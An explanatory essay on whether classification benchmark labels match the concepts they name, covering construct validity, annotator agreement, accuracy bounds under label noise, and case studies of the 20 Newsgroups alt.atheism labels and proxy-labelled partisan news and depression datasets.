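# Whether benchmark labels match the concepts they name, and what a mismatch means for reported model quality

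## Labels, concepts and what an accuracy score measures

A classification benchmark is a collection of items, usually texts or images, each with one label from a fixed list. Researchers use benchmarks to compare machine-learning models. A model picks a label for every item, and its score reflects how often its choice matches the recorded label, called the gold label. For scoring purposes, the gold label is correct by definition.

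A label's name, such as "atheism" or "letter", conveys a concept to readers, but the items under the label may fit that concept poorly. In 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection for text classification, a text's topic label is the online forum where its author posted it. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, the document types come from an archive's filing tags. A label mismatch is a systematic gap between the concept a label names and the items that carry the label. It differs from a label error, which is a single item whose label is wrong under a stated definition of the class. Both matter because people report results in terms of concepts ("the model recognises letters 95% of the time") when the experiment measured how often the model's predictions matched the labels.

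### From items to a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem that specifies what the model has to predict, a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The format dates from the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA, after years of funding machine vision and translation projects that made grand promises, began to judge projects on shared problems with public training data and unseen test data. A fine-tuned model learns from the labelled items in the training part before it is tested, while a zero-shot model relies only on the names or descriptions of the labels.

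The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of test items on which the model's answer equals the gold label. It can mislead when classes differ in size. Suppose a company tests a classifier on 1,000 customer messages, 200 of which carry the label "complaint". A program that never answers "complaint" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 score for that class is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "complaint" answers that match the gold label) and recall (the share of gold "complaint" items that the model finds):

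F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a better model marks 180 messages as complaints and 144 of those match the gold labels, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 is about 0.76, while its accuracy is 90.8%. When there are many classes, researchers often average their F1 scores. Accuracy and F1 both depend only on the model's answers and the gold labels.

### Label, concept and use

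Suppose a company labels every message sent through the complaints form on its website as a "complaint". The label records how the message arrived, while the concept it names is dissatisfaction. Some dissatisfied customers send an ordinary email instead, and some people use the form to ask about opening hours. The company may also want to use a model to decide which customers to phone today, and an angry complaint about a missing refund needs no call if the refund has since arrived. A model can do well at predicting any one of these (use of the form, dissatisfaction or the need for a call) and badly at predicting the other two.

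The route of arrival is a proxy label, one that stands in for the concept because it is easier to observe. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' output, formally defines a closely related case. A label set is "provenance-inherited" if each label is a function of the condition that produced the item, and no one assigned it by reading the item without knowing that condition. Such labels may well be correct, but the condition can leave traces in the items. If the web form puts the same opening line on every message, that line is a shortcut cue, because it predicts the label perfectly but has no bearing on dissatisfaction. One check in the paper is a predictor restricted to surface features such as character sequences, punctuation and formatting. If this predictor can reproduce some of the labels, a model can also reproduce them without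 using the concept.

Even when people read each item carefully, the choice of labels depends on the use. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, cite a project that classified the surface of Mars. The model reached 74% accuracy with 14 terrain types. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into five coarser classes, and a new model reached 92%. Nobody can tell which set of labels is right, or which model is better, without knowing what the map is for. Planners choosing a rover's landing site, for example, would have to decide whether they can do without the finer distinctions.

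### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before benchmarks existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its chief innovation was the term "construct validity", which two committee members explained at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or hostility, that psychologists postulate in people and assume shows up in test performance. Construct validity is at issue whenever no available criterion fully defines that attribute. For instance, a theorist who studies hunger as a tissue need will not accept "hours since feeding" as equivalent to hunger, because the measure leaves out how much energy the animal has used.

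Several of Cronbach and Meehl's examples apply to labels almost unchanged. Thurstone and Chave had checked a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl add that too close a match between scores and attendance would also count against it, since some people attend without enthusiasm and others believe but stay at home. By that reasoning, a near-perfect score against a proxy label should raise suspicion. Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that the criterion deserves more trust than the test. In one example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because he straightened a desk blotter. A count of dots in a drawing test may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening the blotter. A benchmark's gold label has the same role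 as the psychiatrist's rating. People must also agree on the construct before they can agree that a test is valid. If one person means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the first will conclude that the test fails from the same evidence that satisfies the second.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computing. They distinguish a construct from its operationalization, which is the observable quantity that stands in for it and the assumptions linking the two. Their clearest example comes from American health care, where programs for patients with complex illnesses used models that predicted the cost of future care as a stand-in for the need for care. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed, so a model could predict cost very accurately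 and still select the wrong patients. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

One remedy is to compare a measure with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and to check that it does not correlate with measures of unrelated constructs (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Jacobs and Wallach warn that the first check can be falsely reassuring. Scores that use arrests as a proxy for crime will agree with one another, but all will miss crimes that led to no arrest. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists six aspects of construct validity and says that machine-learning practitioners mostly know only one, how well a score predicts external criteria.

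### What must hold before a score supports a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the most explicit account of validity for benchmarks. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and they write the inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, must logically imply the intended claim I. On this view, the complaints dataset may support a claim about which messages came through the form but not one about dissatisfied customers, so the dataset itself is neither valid nor invalid. The assumptions fall into five groups, and stronger claims generally need more of them.

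| Validity | Conditions | What the score then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The model is independent of the test data; the test items are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them | The model's expected error or rank on this learning problem |
| External | Performance holds up on related problems and data; scores are informative about other metrics | The same error or rank on other relevant benchmarks |
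| Content | The learning problem describes the task; the data represent the task's classes; the metric reflects performance on the task | Error or rank on the task as a theoretical matter |
| Consequential | The metric reflects what errors cost the user; the task meets the requirements of the application | Usefulness in that application |
| Auxiliary | The models are diverse enough; the data include all relevant features | The best performance possible on the task |

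Label mismatch is a failure of content validity that can occur without affecting internal validity. With a large, fresh and random sample of messages, the company could estimate accurately how often its model's output matches the route by which a message arrived. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the wrong quantity.

The metric can also stop a score from measuring the concept that the labels name. The ImageNet competition for image recognition counted a model as right if the gold label was among its five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" was a correct answer for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". The consequential conditions concern users. Weather models that do well on the WeatherBench benchmark often produce blurred forecasts at longer range, and its usual metrics penalise errors on storms too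 lightly for someone who has to issue warnings. The auxiliary conditions matter for claims about what is possible. Every entrant in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted young people's life events poorly, but the reason could just as easily have been a small sample or missing variables as the unpredictability of lives.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference, then its conditions, then the evidence for and against each condition, and finally narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, they gave up the claim that its error rates hold for image classification in general and kept a claim about how the models rank.

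### Annotator agreement

When people label items by reading them, dataset builders usually have two or more annotators label the same items and report how far they agree. Raw agreement overstates the case, since two people who answered at random would agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both say "statement" on 20 and both say "request" on 50, so observed agreement is 0.70. One coder uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. Two people who picked labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54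 of the items. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. If both coders label 95% of utterances as statements, chance agreement is 90.5%, so coders who agree on 90% do slightly worse than chance.

Low agreement suggests that some annotators are wrong or that the categories do not suit the material. High agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right because, as Artstein and Poesio note, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If two clerks identify complaints only by whether messages came through the form, they will agree on every message, with a kappa of 1, but their agreement does not make the label fit the concept any better.

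### Random errors and systematic errors

Jacobs and Wallach use height to illustrate the difference between random and systematic error. Repeated ruler readings scatter around the true height, so their average converges on it. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. Label errors can also be random, as when a tired annotator occasionally presses the wrong key, or systematic, as when a rule assigns all messages of a certain sort to the wrong class. A model can learn the pattern in systematic errors.

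Real label sets usually contain both random error and bias. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, compared three sets of labels for the same 80,476 emails, one from the organisers of a spam-filtering competition and two from a pool of web volunteers. The two volunteer sets disagreed with each other on 10% of the messages, about what one would expect if each contained 5% random error. (The kappa between them works out to 0.79.) Both volunteer sets marked 59.6% of the messages as spam, against 57.5% in the organisers' set, a difference too large to be due to chance. The organisers seem to have applied a somewhat different idea of spam. Which side was biased depends on how spam is defined, and Cormack and Kołcz chose to define the true class as the majority opinion of an infinite population of such volunteers.

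### How far an accuracy score can be from the truth

Let a be the rate at which a model matches the labels and q the rate at which the labels match the concept. The rate c at which the model matches the concept then lies within these bounds:

a + q − 1 ≤ c ≤ 1 − |a − q|

The lower bound follows because the model is right wherever it agrees with a correct label. It disagrees with the label on 1 − a of the items and the label is wrong on 1 − q, so at most (1 − a) + (1 − q) of the items fall outside that group. The upper bound follows because the model does best when as many of its disagreements as possible correct wrong labels. If the number of disagreements differs from the number of wrong labels, the model is wrong on at least the difference. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, had already derived bounds on a classifier's true error when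 its errors and the labeller's may be related.

Suppose a = 0.95 and q = 0.90. Among 1,000 items with two possible labels, the model disagrees with the gold label on 50, and 100 gold labels are wrong. The model's true accuracy depends on how many of the 50 disagreements fall on items with wrong gold labels.

| Where the model departs from the label | Wrong labels it repeats | Items on which it matches the concept |
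|---|---|---|
| Only on wrongly labelled items | 50 | 950 |
| Equally often on rightly and wrongly labelled items | 95 | 860 |
| Only on rightly labelled items | 100 | 850 |

So a reported accuracy of 95% could mean anything from 85% to 95% accuracy on the concept. The middle row assumes independence, so c = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. With more than two classes the figure is slightly lower, because a model's answer can differ from a wrong label and still be wrong.

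In the middle row, independence means that the model matches wrong labels at the same rate as right ones. Random label errors better fit a second sense of independence, in which whether the label is wrong has nothing to do with whether the model is wrong about the concept. The expected score is then a = cq + (1 − c)(1 − q). If 90% of the labels are correct, a model that is right about the concept 95% of the time scores only 0.86, and a perfect model scores 0.90. No model can be expected to score higher, because random errors can't be predicted. A model that scores 0.95 on labels that are 90% correct repeats half of the wrong ones even in the table's most favourable row. That score is therefore evidence that the label errors have a pattern and that the model has learned it, unless the test answers leaked into its training data.

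If label errors are random in the second sense, model rankings are fairly reliable. With two classes and q = 0.90, a ten-point difference between two models on the concept shrinks to eight points on the benchmark, but the better model still scores higher on average. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves more generally that a perfect classifier still has the highest expected benchmark accuracy, as long as the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class and the correct label remains the most likely one for each class.

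Systematic errors remove that protection. Suppose the 100 wrong labels in the company's test set are 60 polite enquiries that came through the complaints form and 40 angry emails that did not. A model that judges dissatisfaction perfectly scores 0.90. A second model, which has learned to look for the form's opening line, repeats all 100 wrong labels, gets 50 of the others wrong and scores 0.95. It is five points ahead on the benchmark but fifteen points behind at judging dissatisfaction. Fine-tuning makes this outcome more likely, because the training part has the same errors as the test part and a model that learns them scores higher by repeating them. A zero-shot model has had no chance to learn them from the benchmark's labels, and it loses marks when it classifies the mislabelled messages correctly.

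Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) reports that researchers routinely treat the older test as perfect. The alternative is to assume that the two tests err independently given the patient's true condition, but the paper describes this assumption as generally untenable.

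In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to measure how labelling errors affect a model's score. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the remaining 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels, because some of its apparent mistakes were correct answers. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low values of kappa its score against the corrupted labels was too high. The kappa below which this happened depended on how strongly the features were related to the true labels. Scores were inflated only below about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong, but could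 be inflated even above 0.8 when it was weak. Computational linguists widely took 0.8 as a guarantee of good data.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels there predict the other's. An association reveals a pattern that a model could learn, but the lack of an association doesn't prove there is no pattern. The test needs labels from at least two people who have read the items, so it can't be run on proxy labels alone, such as those taken from a form or a forum.

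In the spam study, Cormack and Kołcz point out that if 6% of the labels were wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with twice as many errors would appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter could look better. In their own comparison of 17 filters, the most accurate had a measured error of 6.8% against one set of volunteer labels and 1.8% against the organisers' labels. Head-to-head comparisons still ranked the filters in much the same order under all three label sets, with no statistically significant reversals. The results varied more when filters were judged by how reliably they scored spam above legitimate mail. On that measure, one filter looked mediocre against the organisers' labels but came first by a wide margin against labels that Cormack and Kołcz had built by combining all the filters' classifications.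 They concede that these combined labels may partly reflect the filters' shared tendencies.

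## 20 Newsgroups: topic labels taken from the forum where a text was posted

20 Newsgroups is a collection of about 20,000 messages from Usenet, a network of public discussion forums. The forums, or newsgroups, have names such as sci.space and rec.sport.hockey, which indicate what they are for. Each message is labelled with the name of the newsgroup where it was posted, so nobody had to read the messages to label them. Researchers usually treat these names as topics, and a model that correctly assigns messages to alt.atheism gets credit for recognising texts about atheism. *ISBC* (2026), a paper on compact numerical codes for texts, still includes the dataset among its test collections.

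Sources disagree about where the texts came from and when. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (Cech, Wegen and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the labels, describes the texts as messages from e-mail lists of the late 1990s. Both details appear to be wrong. UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes them as Usenet articles, a thousand from each group, and lists a 1996 technical report that had already used them. McCallum's *Data* credits Ken Lang of Carnegie Mellon University with collecting them in the mid-1990s. The scikit-learn developers date the newsgroups to 1993 in *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a change to their machine-learning library. That fits the messages, one of which replies to a post whose identifier contains the date 11 May 1993. The late-1990s date may come from the archive's copy, which Tom Mitchell donated in September 1999. Papers often cite Lang's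 *NewsWeeder* (1995), on a system for filtering Usenet news, as the dataset's source, although Cech and colleagues note that the dataset apparently was not included in that paper.

Three versions of the dataset circulate. The original has 19,997 messages, a second version without duplicates has 18,846, and a third, which keeps only the sender and subject lines of the headers, has 18,828. Senders posted about 4% of the original messages to several groups at once, and could have done the same with many others. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014) points out that someone who posted to one group may not have known that a similar one existed, and some of the twenty groups are very close in scope, such as those for IBM and Macintosh hardware.

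### A close reading of alt.atheism

Cech and colleagues first examined how researchers justify using the dataset. They took 15 papers from the top Google Scholar results for 2015 onwards and checked whether each one named a source for the data, specified a version, described the contents, showed an example and analysed whether the data suited its purpose. Eleven gave a source, at least indirectly, eight made clear which version they used, and five said something about the contents. One showed a document but didn't discuss it, and none analysed whether the data was suitable. Google Scholar's results change over time, and Cech and colleagues concede that their review is neither replicable nor systematic. It is still fair evidence that researchers habitually use the dataset without analysing its suitability, since a single well-known paper that did so would have changed the result.

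They then read the posts using two techniques from grounded theory, a method sociologists developed to build explanations from qualitative material. Close reading is examining items one at a time, and coding is assigning each item to one of a set of descriptive categories. They chose alt.atheism because it comes first alphabetically, and started from the assumption that posts with this label are about atheism. Document 51060, an introductory article on atheism, fit this assumption. But when they coded 100 posts in file order into eleven categories, 26 belonged in the atheism category and the other 74 belonged elsewhere.

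Document 51194, posted in alt.atheism, illustrates how Cech and colleagues decided whether a post was about atheism. Its author agrees with an earlier poster that a correlation between two trends, such as a rise in depression and some other social change, does not justify a sweeping claim. The post offers rival explanations, including television, fundamentalism, designer drugs and a communist plot, and ends by saying that sex outside marriage cannot be the only cause of depression and the decline of the nuclear family. It does not mention atheism. Cech and colleagues reconstructed the thread and found that the participants had been arguing about whether the growing number of atheists was connected to the growing number of people with depression. This explains why the post was in alt.atheism, but the explanation is not in the text that a model receives, so they coded the post as not about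 atheism.

Suppose a model assigns 90 of these 100 posts to alt.atheism, so its recall on the label is 90%. If the ten posts it missed are all about atheism, it has found 16 of the 26 that are, and its recall on the concept is 62%. If none of the ten is about atheism, it has found all 26, and its recall on the concept is 100%. Posts about atheism therefore make up between 18% and 29% of its 90 correct answers. The model is also marked wrong if it assigns an argument about God's existence from talk.religion.misc to alt.atheism, even if most readers would say the post is about atheism.

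### The plots, and MNIST as a contrast

Because 20,000 posts are too many to read closely, Cech and colleagues added a check that covers all of them. They used two topic models, latent semantic indexing (LSI) and latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which represent each post by the groups of words that tend to occur together in it. They then used t-SNE to turn these representations into two-dimensional maps on which similar posts should lie close together. For this step they reversed their earlier assumption, now assuming that the dataset was well suited to learning concepts and looking for evidence against that.

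Posts from alt.atheism were widely scattered on both maps. On each map, the post nearest to the introductory article was also about atheism. On the LSI map, the post about depression was more than 200 times as far from the introductory article as the nearest post was. The most distant alt.atheism post on that map was an overview of the group's regular postings for new readers, and on the LDA map it was a comment on a book by Noam Chomsky. Cech and colleagues judged that neither was about atheism and concluded that the label was imprecise.

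The maps add little to the reading. Cech and colleagues acknowledge that any projection of this kind distorts the data. In particular, t-SNE is good at keeping close neighbours together but does not preserve long distances, so the factor of 200 means very little. Topic models also respond to vocabulary, so two posts about atheism could land far apart if one discusses fossils and the other scripture. A class could therefore be scattered either because its posts have no common topic or because they discuss one topic in many different ways.

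MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, served as the positive case. Cech and colleagues looked at the first 100 images labelled 0 and recognised a zero in every one. On the t-SNE map, the zeros formed a dense cluster that included even a noisy image. One oddly shaped zero ended up among the sevens, but the researchers could still read it as a zero. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), a study of ten datasets, also suggests that the labels are good. It confirmed only 15 errors among MNIST's 10,000 test images. The training set also contains a few mislabelled images, and *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) reproduces four of them.

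MNIST's labels also come from the way the items arose. Census Bureau employees and high-school students copied specified digits onto forms, and each label is the digit the writer was told to copy. So a label can match its concept very well even if nobody assigned it by looking at the item. The match depends on how much freedom people had. Someone told to copy a 0 will almost always write one, but people posting in alt.atheism were free to discuss subjects other than atheism. The comparison favors MNIST a little, because readers rarely disagree about whether an image shows a zero and often disagree about what a conversation is about.

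### Headers, signatures and names

If most posts in a group are not about its nominal topic, a model must be getting its high scores from something else. One source is text that shows where a message came from. A header includes the sender's computer and institution, a signature identifies the sender, and a quoted passage often includes another member's e-mail address. People tended to post repeatedly in the same groups. Cech and colleagues counted 8,644 sender addresses in the dataset, and the 293 that appeared on ten or more posts accounted for 27% of all posts. A model that recognizes frequent posters can therefore assign many messages to the right group without using their content.

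scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a page of the library's documentation, demonstrates how much this can matter. The example uses four of the twenty groups (alt.atheism, talk.religion.misc, comp.graphics and sci.space) and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that weighs the evidence from each word separately. The training posts date from before a certain day and the test posts from after it. With the complete messages, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the four classes, was 0.882. Removing headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts brought it down to 0.773. After the same text had gone from the training posts as well, the score was 0.770. Among the words that most strongly indicated alt.atheism in the complete messages were "keith", "livesey", "caltech" and "sgi", which are names of people and institutions. The developers recommend removing this material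 whenever anyone evaluates a classifier on the dataset.

The eleven-point fall is only partly due to lost clues about identity. Quoted passages also contain much of the argument, and a short reply may make no sense without them. After removing headers, signatures and quotations, *ISBC* dropped 625 of the 18,846 posts, about one in thirty, because they had fewer than 20 characters left. The filtering is also imperfect, so some clues to identity remain in the "clean" text.

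A second page, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, lists the most influential words for another classifier after filtering. For sci.space they are "space", "like", "nasa", "orbit" and "launch". For alt.atheism they are "don" (presumably from "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post". Apart from "religion", these are words one would expect in any argument. The lists are consistent with what Cech and colleagues found in alt.atheism, and suggest that other labels in the dataset are much closer to the topics they name.

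Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether a classifier trained on newsgroup posts had learned the topic. Their method, LIME, explains a single prediction by removing random words from the text, recording how the classifier's output changes, and fitting a simple model to those changes to estimate how much each word contributed. They applied it to a classifier that distinguished atheism from Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Among the words behind one of its predictions were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even with the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters.

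Ribeiro and colleagues next collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity from a web directory and other lists that people had compiled. They tested two versions of the classifier, one trained on the original posts and one trained after they manually removed many features that would not carry over to other texts.

| Training text | Accuracy on 20 Newsgroups | Accuracy on web pages |
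|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Posts without many of the newsgroup-specific features | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the web pages, so the classifier with the better benchmark score had learned very little that was useful there. Someone choosing between the two by benchmark score alone would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in style as well as origin, so even a model that had learned only about religion would probably lose some accuracy on them. But that difference affects both classifiers, so it cannot easily explain why their ranking reversed.

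Crowd workers with no training in machine learning were able to find the misleading words. Ribeiro and colleagues showed them LIME's explanations and asked them to strike out words that seemed irrelevant, though the workers did not know about the web pages. Three rounds took each sequence of workers just under eleven minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

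### Why another study found an error rate of about 1%

Northcutt and colleagues reported that 1.09% of the labels in the 20 Newsgroups test set are wrong, while Cech and colleagues found 74 in 100 posts to be off topic. These findings are compatible because the two teams asked different questions.

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning, an automatic method that flags an item when a model trained on the dataset's own labels predicts another class with high confidence. It flagged 93 of the 7,532 test posts. Five crowd workers saw each flagged post with typical examples from its own newsgroup and from the one the model predicted, and said whether the post belonged to the first group, the second, both or neither. The researchers counted a post as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label alone, and 82 posts met this criterion.

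| | Cech and colleagues | Northcutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the post about atheism? | Does the post look misfiled among the newsgroups? |
| Posts that people read | 100 from alt.atheism | 93 that a model had flagged, from all groups |
| Judged not to fit | 74 | 82 |
| Share reported | 74% of the posts read | 1.09% of all 7,532 test posts |

The post about depression shows why the answers differ so much. Most conversations in alt.atheism wander off topic, so the post resembles many others there. A model trained on such posts learns to assign them to alt.atheism and is unlikely to flag this one. Even if it had, the workers would have compared the post with other messages from the group and might have judged that it belonged. The method can find a hockey report in a group about medicine, but it is poorly suited to finding a whole group whose messages do not match its name,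 because it learns what each class contains from the labels themselves.

The figure of 1.09% is also less clear-cut than it seems. A majority of workers chose the other group as the right one for only 22 of the 82 posts. A majority said that both groups fitted for 12 posts and that neither did for 5, and there was no majority on the remaining 43. There may also be many more misfiled posts, because nobody read the 7,439 that the model had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds. The two studies' figures are not interchangeable. The 1.09% is a starting point for estimating how many labels are errors, given what each newsgroup contains, but it does not show whether the labels identify topics.

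### How far to trust the 26 in 100

Cech and colleagues read 100 posts from one of the twenty classes, about half a percent of the dataset. If those posts had been a random sample from alt.atheism, the true share of posts about atheism would probably lie between 18% and 35%. But they took the posts in file order, which appears to follow the order in which messages reached a news server, so neighbouring files often come from the same few threads. One long digression could therefore account for many of the 74 posts that were not about atheism.

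Cech and colleagues also do not report how many people coded each post or how often the coders agreed, so there is no kappa to compare with other studies. This matters because coders could disagree about which posts fit the concept. The second scikit-learn page reproduces a long post by an alt.atheism regular, with a subject line that mentions both morality and atheists. The writer argues about whether animals that instinctively avoid killing their own kind are acting morally. One coder might file this under ethics, while another might see it as part of the old debate about whether morality needs a god. The overview for new readers is another doubtful case. Cech and colleagues treated it as a document about the forum, but it directs people to articles with titles such as "Introduction to Atheism".

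The coding rule can also change the result. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings (2026)* describes an audit of 750 sentences labeled with the topics of the Wikipedia articles they came from. One of the paper's authors counted a sentence as a match even if a reader would need outside knowledge to connect it with the topic, and found that 17.9% did not match. The paper also notes that annotators who lack the relevant knowledge tend to record a mismatch. Cech and colleagues applied a stricter rule. They knew how the post about depression was connected with atheism but excluded it because the connection was not in the text. A more generous rule would raise the count of 26 by an unknown amount.

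A second coder would have to move 25 of the 74 excluded posts into the atheism category for a bare majority of the 100 to fit the label. The claim that a large part of alt.atheism is about other things is therefore much safer than the exact number. Anyone can recode the posts, since the Potsdam group has released its work as *Coding for 100 files of alt.atheism of the 20 Newsgroups dataset* (2023).

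There is less evidence from other groups, but it suggests the same pattern. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* gives an example from talk.politics.mideast that consists of two people trading insults about a dog. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which uses language models to sort texts into categories, covers 18,331 of the posts. Its system put 1,314 of them into a category for commentary on American politics and law, and only 33% of these came from talk.politics.misc. Others were arguments about encryption law from sci.crypt, about a right to dark skies from sci.space, and about casualties of the Gulf War from alt.atheism. Of the posts from talk.politics.misc, 57% went into this category, 19% into one about gender, sexuality and reproductive rights, and 11% into one about the siege at Waco. These percentages depend on the categories the language models chose, but the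 examples show threads drifting from their group's subject in several parts of the dataset. They don't show how often this happens in groups with a narrow purpose, such as misc.forsale or rec.sport.hockey.

### Whether the results are meaningless

Cech and colleagues conclude that any model trained on the assumption that labels match topics produces "meaningless results". They also doubt that performance on the dataset is a good indicator of a model's general quality. One reply is that the labels accurately record where people posted. Some early users described the task this way. In lecture notes, for example, Riddle (1999) describes it as a "newsgroup posting service" that assigns documents to the appropriate newsgroup, and reports 89% accuracy for a program, compared with 5% for random guessing.

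That reply works if the claim is about predicting where a message was posted. Names and institutions are then legitimate clues, since a regular contributor's next message may well go to the same group, though they would be useless for messages from other people or other years. The reply works less well for a service that recommends the appropriate group, which is slightly different from what the labels record. The person posting may have known of only one suitable group, or may have strayed from the group's subject long before.

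"Meaningless" is too strong a word, even for claims about topics. Ribeiro and colleagues' cleaned classifier was trained with only newsgroup labels, yet it classified 69% of the web pages correctly, so the labels must contain some information about religion and atheism. The influential words for sci.space suggest that some of the other labels contain much more information about their topics. Cech and colleagues trained no classifier, and one class is too few to judge all twenty. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a high score on alt.atheism does not establish that a model recognises texts about atheism, and the score alone is not enough to tell how far short the model falls.

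A more accurate name would remove part of the problem. For one of its analyses, *ISBC* merges alt.atheism with soc.religion.christian and the four talk groups into a single class called "discussion". The post about depression fits that name much better than "atheism", although "discussion" describes a kind of conversation, not a topic.

Their doubt about general quality is harder to dismiss. Researchers mostly use 20 Newsgroups to compare methods, and a comparison can still be valid with poor labels if they affect every method equally. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, the labels affected the two classifiers unequally, and the one that relied more on names and headers scored higher. But the experiment compared only that pair, which differed in training text rather than learning method. Northcutt and colleagues tested how corrected labels affect rankings only on image datasets, so their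 study doesn't show how often the method that scores higher on 20 Newsgroups is worse at recognising topics.

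## Partisan news and depression: labels borrowed from the publisher or the author

A few people can rate several hundred news publishers far faster than they could read every article those publishers put out, so researchers often rate each publisher once and give all its articles that rating. 20 Newsgroups similarly labels each message with the name of its forum. In mental-health research, they search social media for people who wrote something like "I was diagnosed with depression" and apply that label to everything those people posted. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, describes one such dataset, which contains the posting histories of 9,921 Reddit users who reported a diagnosis and 107,316 controls. Labelling posts directly is much slower. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist read Reddit posts sentence by sentence and marked those that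 expressed any of nine symptoms of depression.

Proxy labels like these rest on assumptions. In *DpgMedia2019*, a Dutch news dataset, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) assume that partisan publishers print more partisan articles than other publishers do, so the labels contain some errors but more information than noise. Researchers who use self-reported diagnoses assume that people report them truthfully and write much as other patients do. Researchers can test the first assumption by having people read some of the articles, and the second by having clinicians examine some of the users, then comparing the results with the proxy labels.

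### The hyperpartisan news task

The best-known comparison for news comes from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) reports on a contest to detect hyperpartisan articles, defined as one-sided pieces, whether left-wing or right-wing, that ignore opposing views or attack them fiercely. The organisers built two datasets.

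| | Labelled by article | Labelled by publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,273 | 754,000 |
| Source of the label | Three people rated each article | Two published lists rated the publisher |
| Articles released to the teams | 645 | 750,000 |
| Hidden test articles | 628 | 4,000 |

For the small dataset, annotators used a five-point scale from "no hyperpartisan content" to "extreme". The organisers dropped articles with low agreement or an overall rating of "not sure". Agreement on the rest was 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators. For the large dataset, the organisers combined lists from BuzzFeed News and the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Each list rated several hundred publishers, and their ratings differed for only nine, but this agreement about publishers is not evidence about individual articles.

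Half the articles in each test set were hyperpartisan, so guessing would score 0.5. No publisher appeared in both the training and test parts of a dataset, so models couldn't score well by recognising a particular website. Models could still learn traits that many hyperpartisan publishers share, such as favourite subjects.

Forty-two teams, named after fictional journalists, submitted software. The table shows the accuracy and rank of five of them on each test set.

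| Team | Labelled by article | Labelled by publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | 0.822 (1st) | 0.643 (8th) |
| Dick Preston | 0.803 (5th) | 0.514 (27th) |
| Joseph Rouletabille | 0.725 (21st) | 0.680 (2nd) |
| Tintin | 0.656 (27th) | 0.706 (1st) |
| Brenda Starr | 0.575 (36th) | 0.664 (3rd) |

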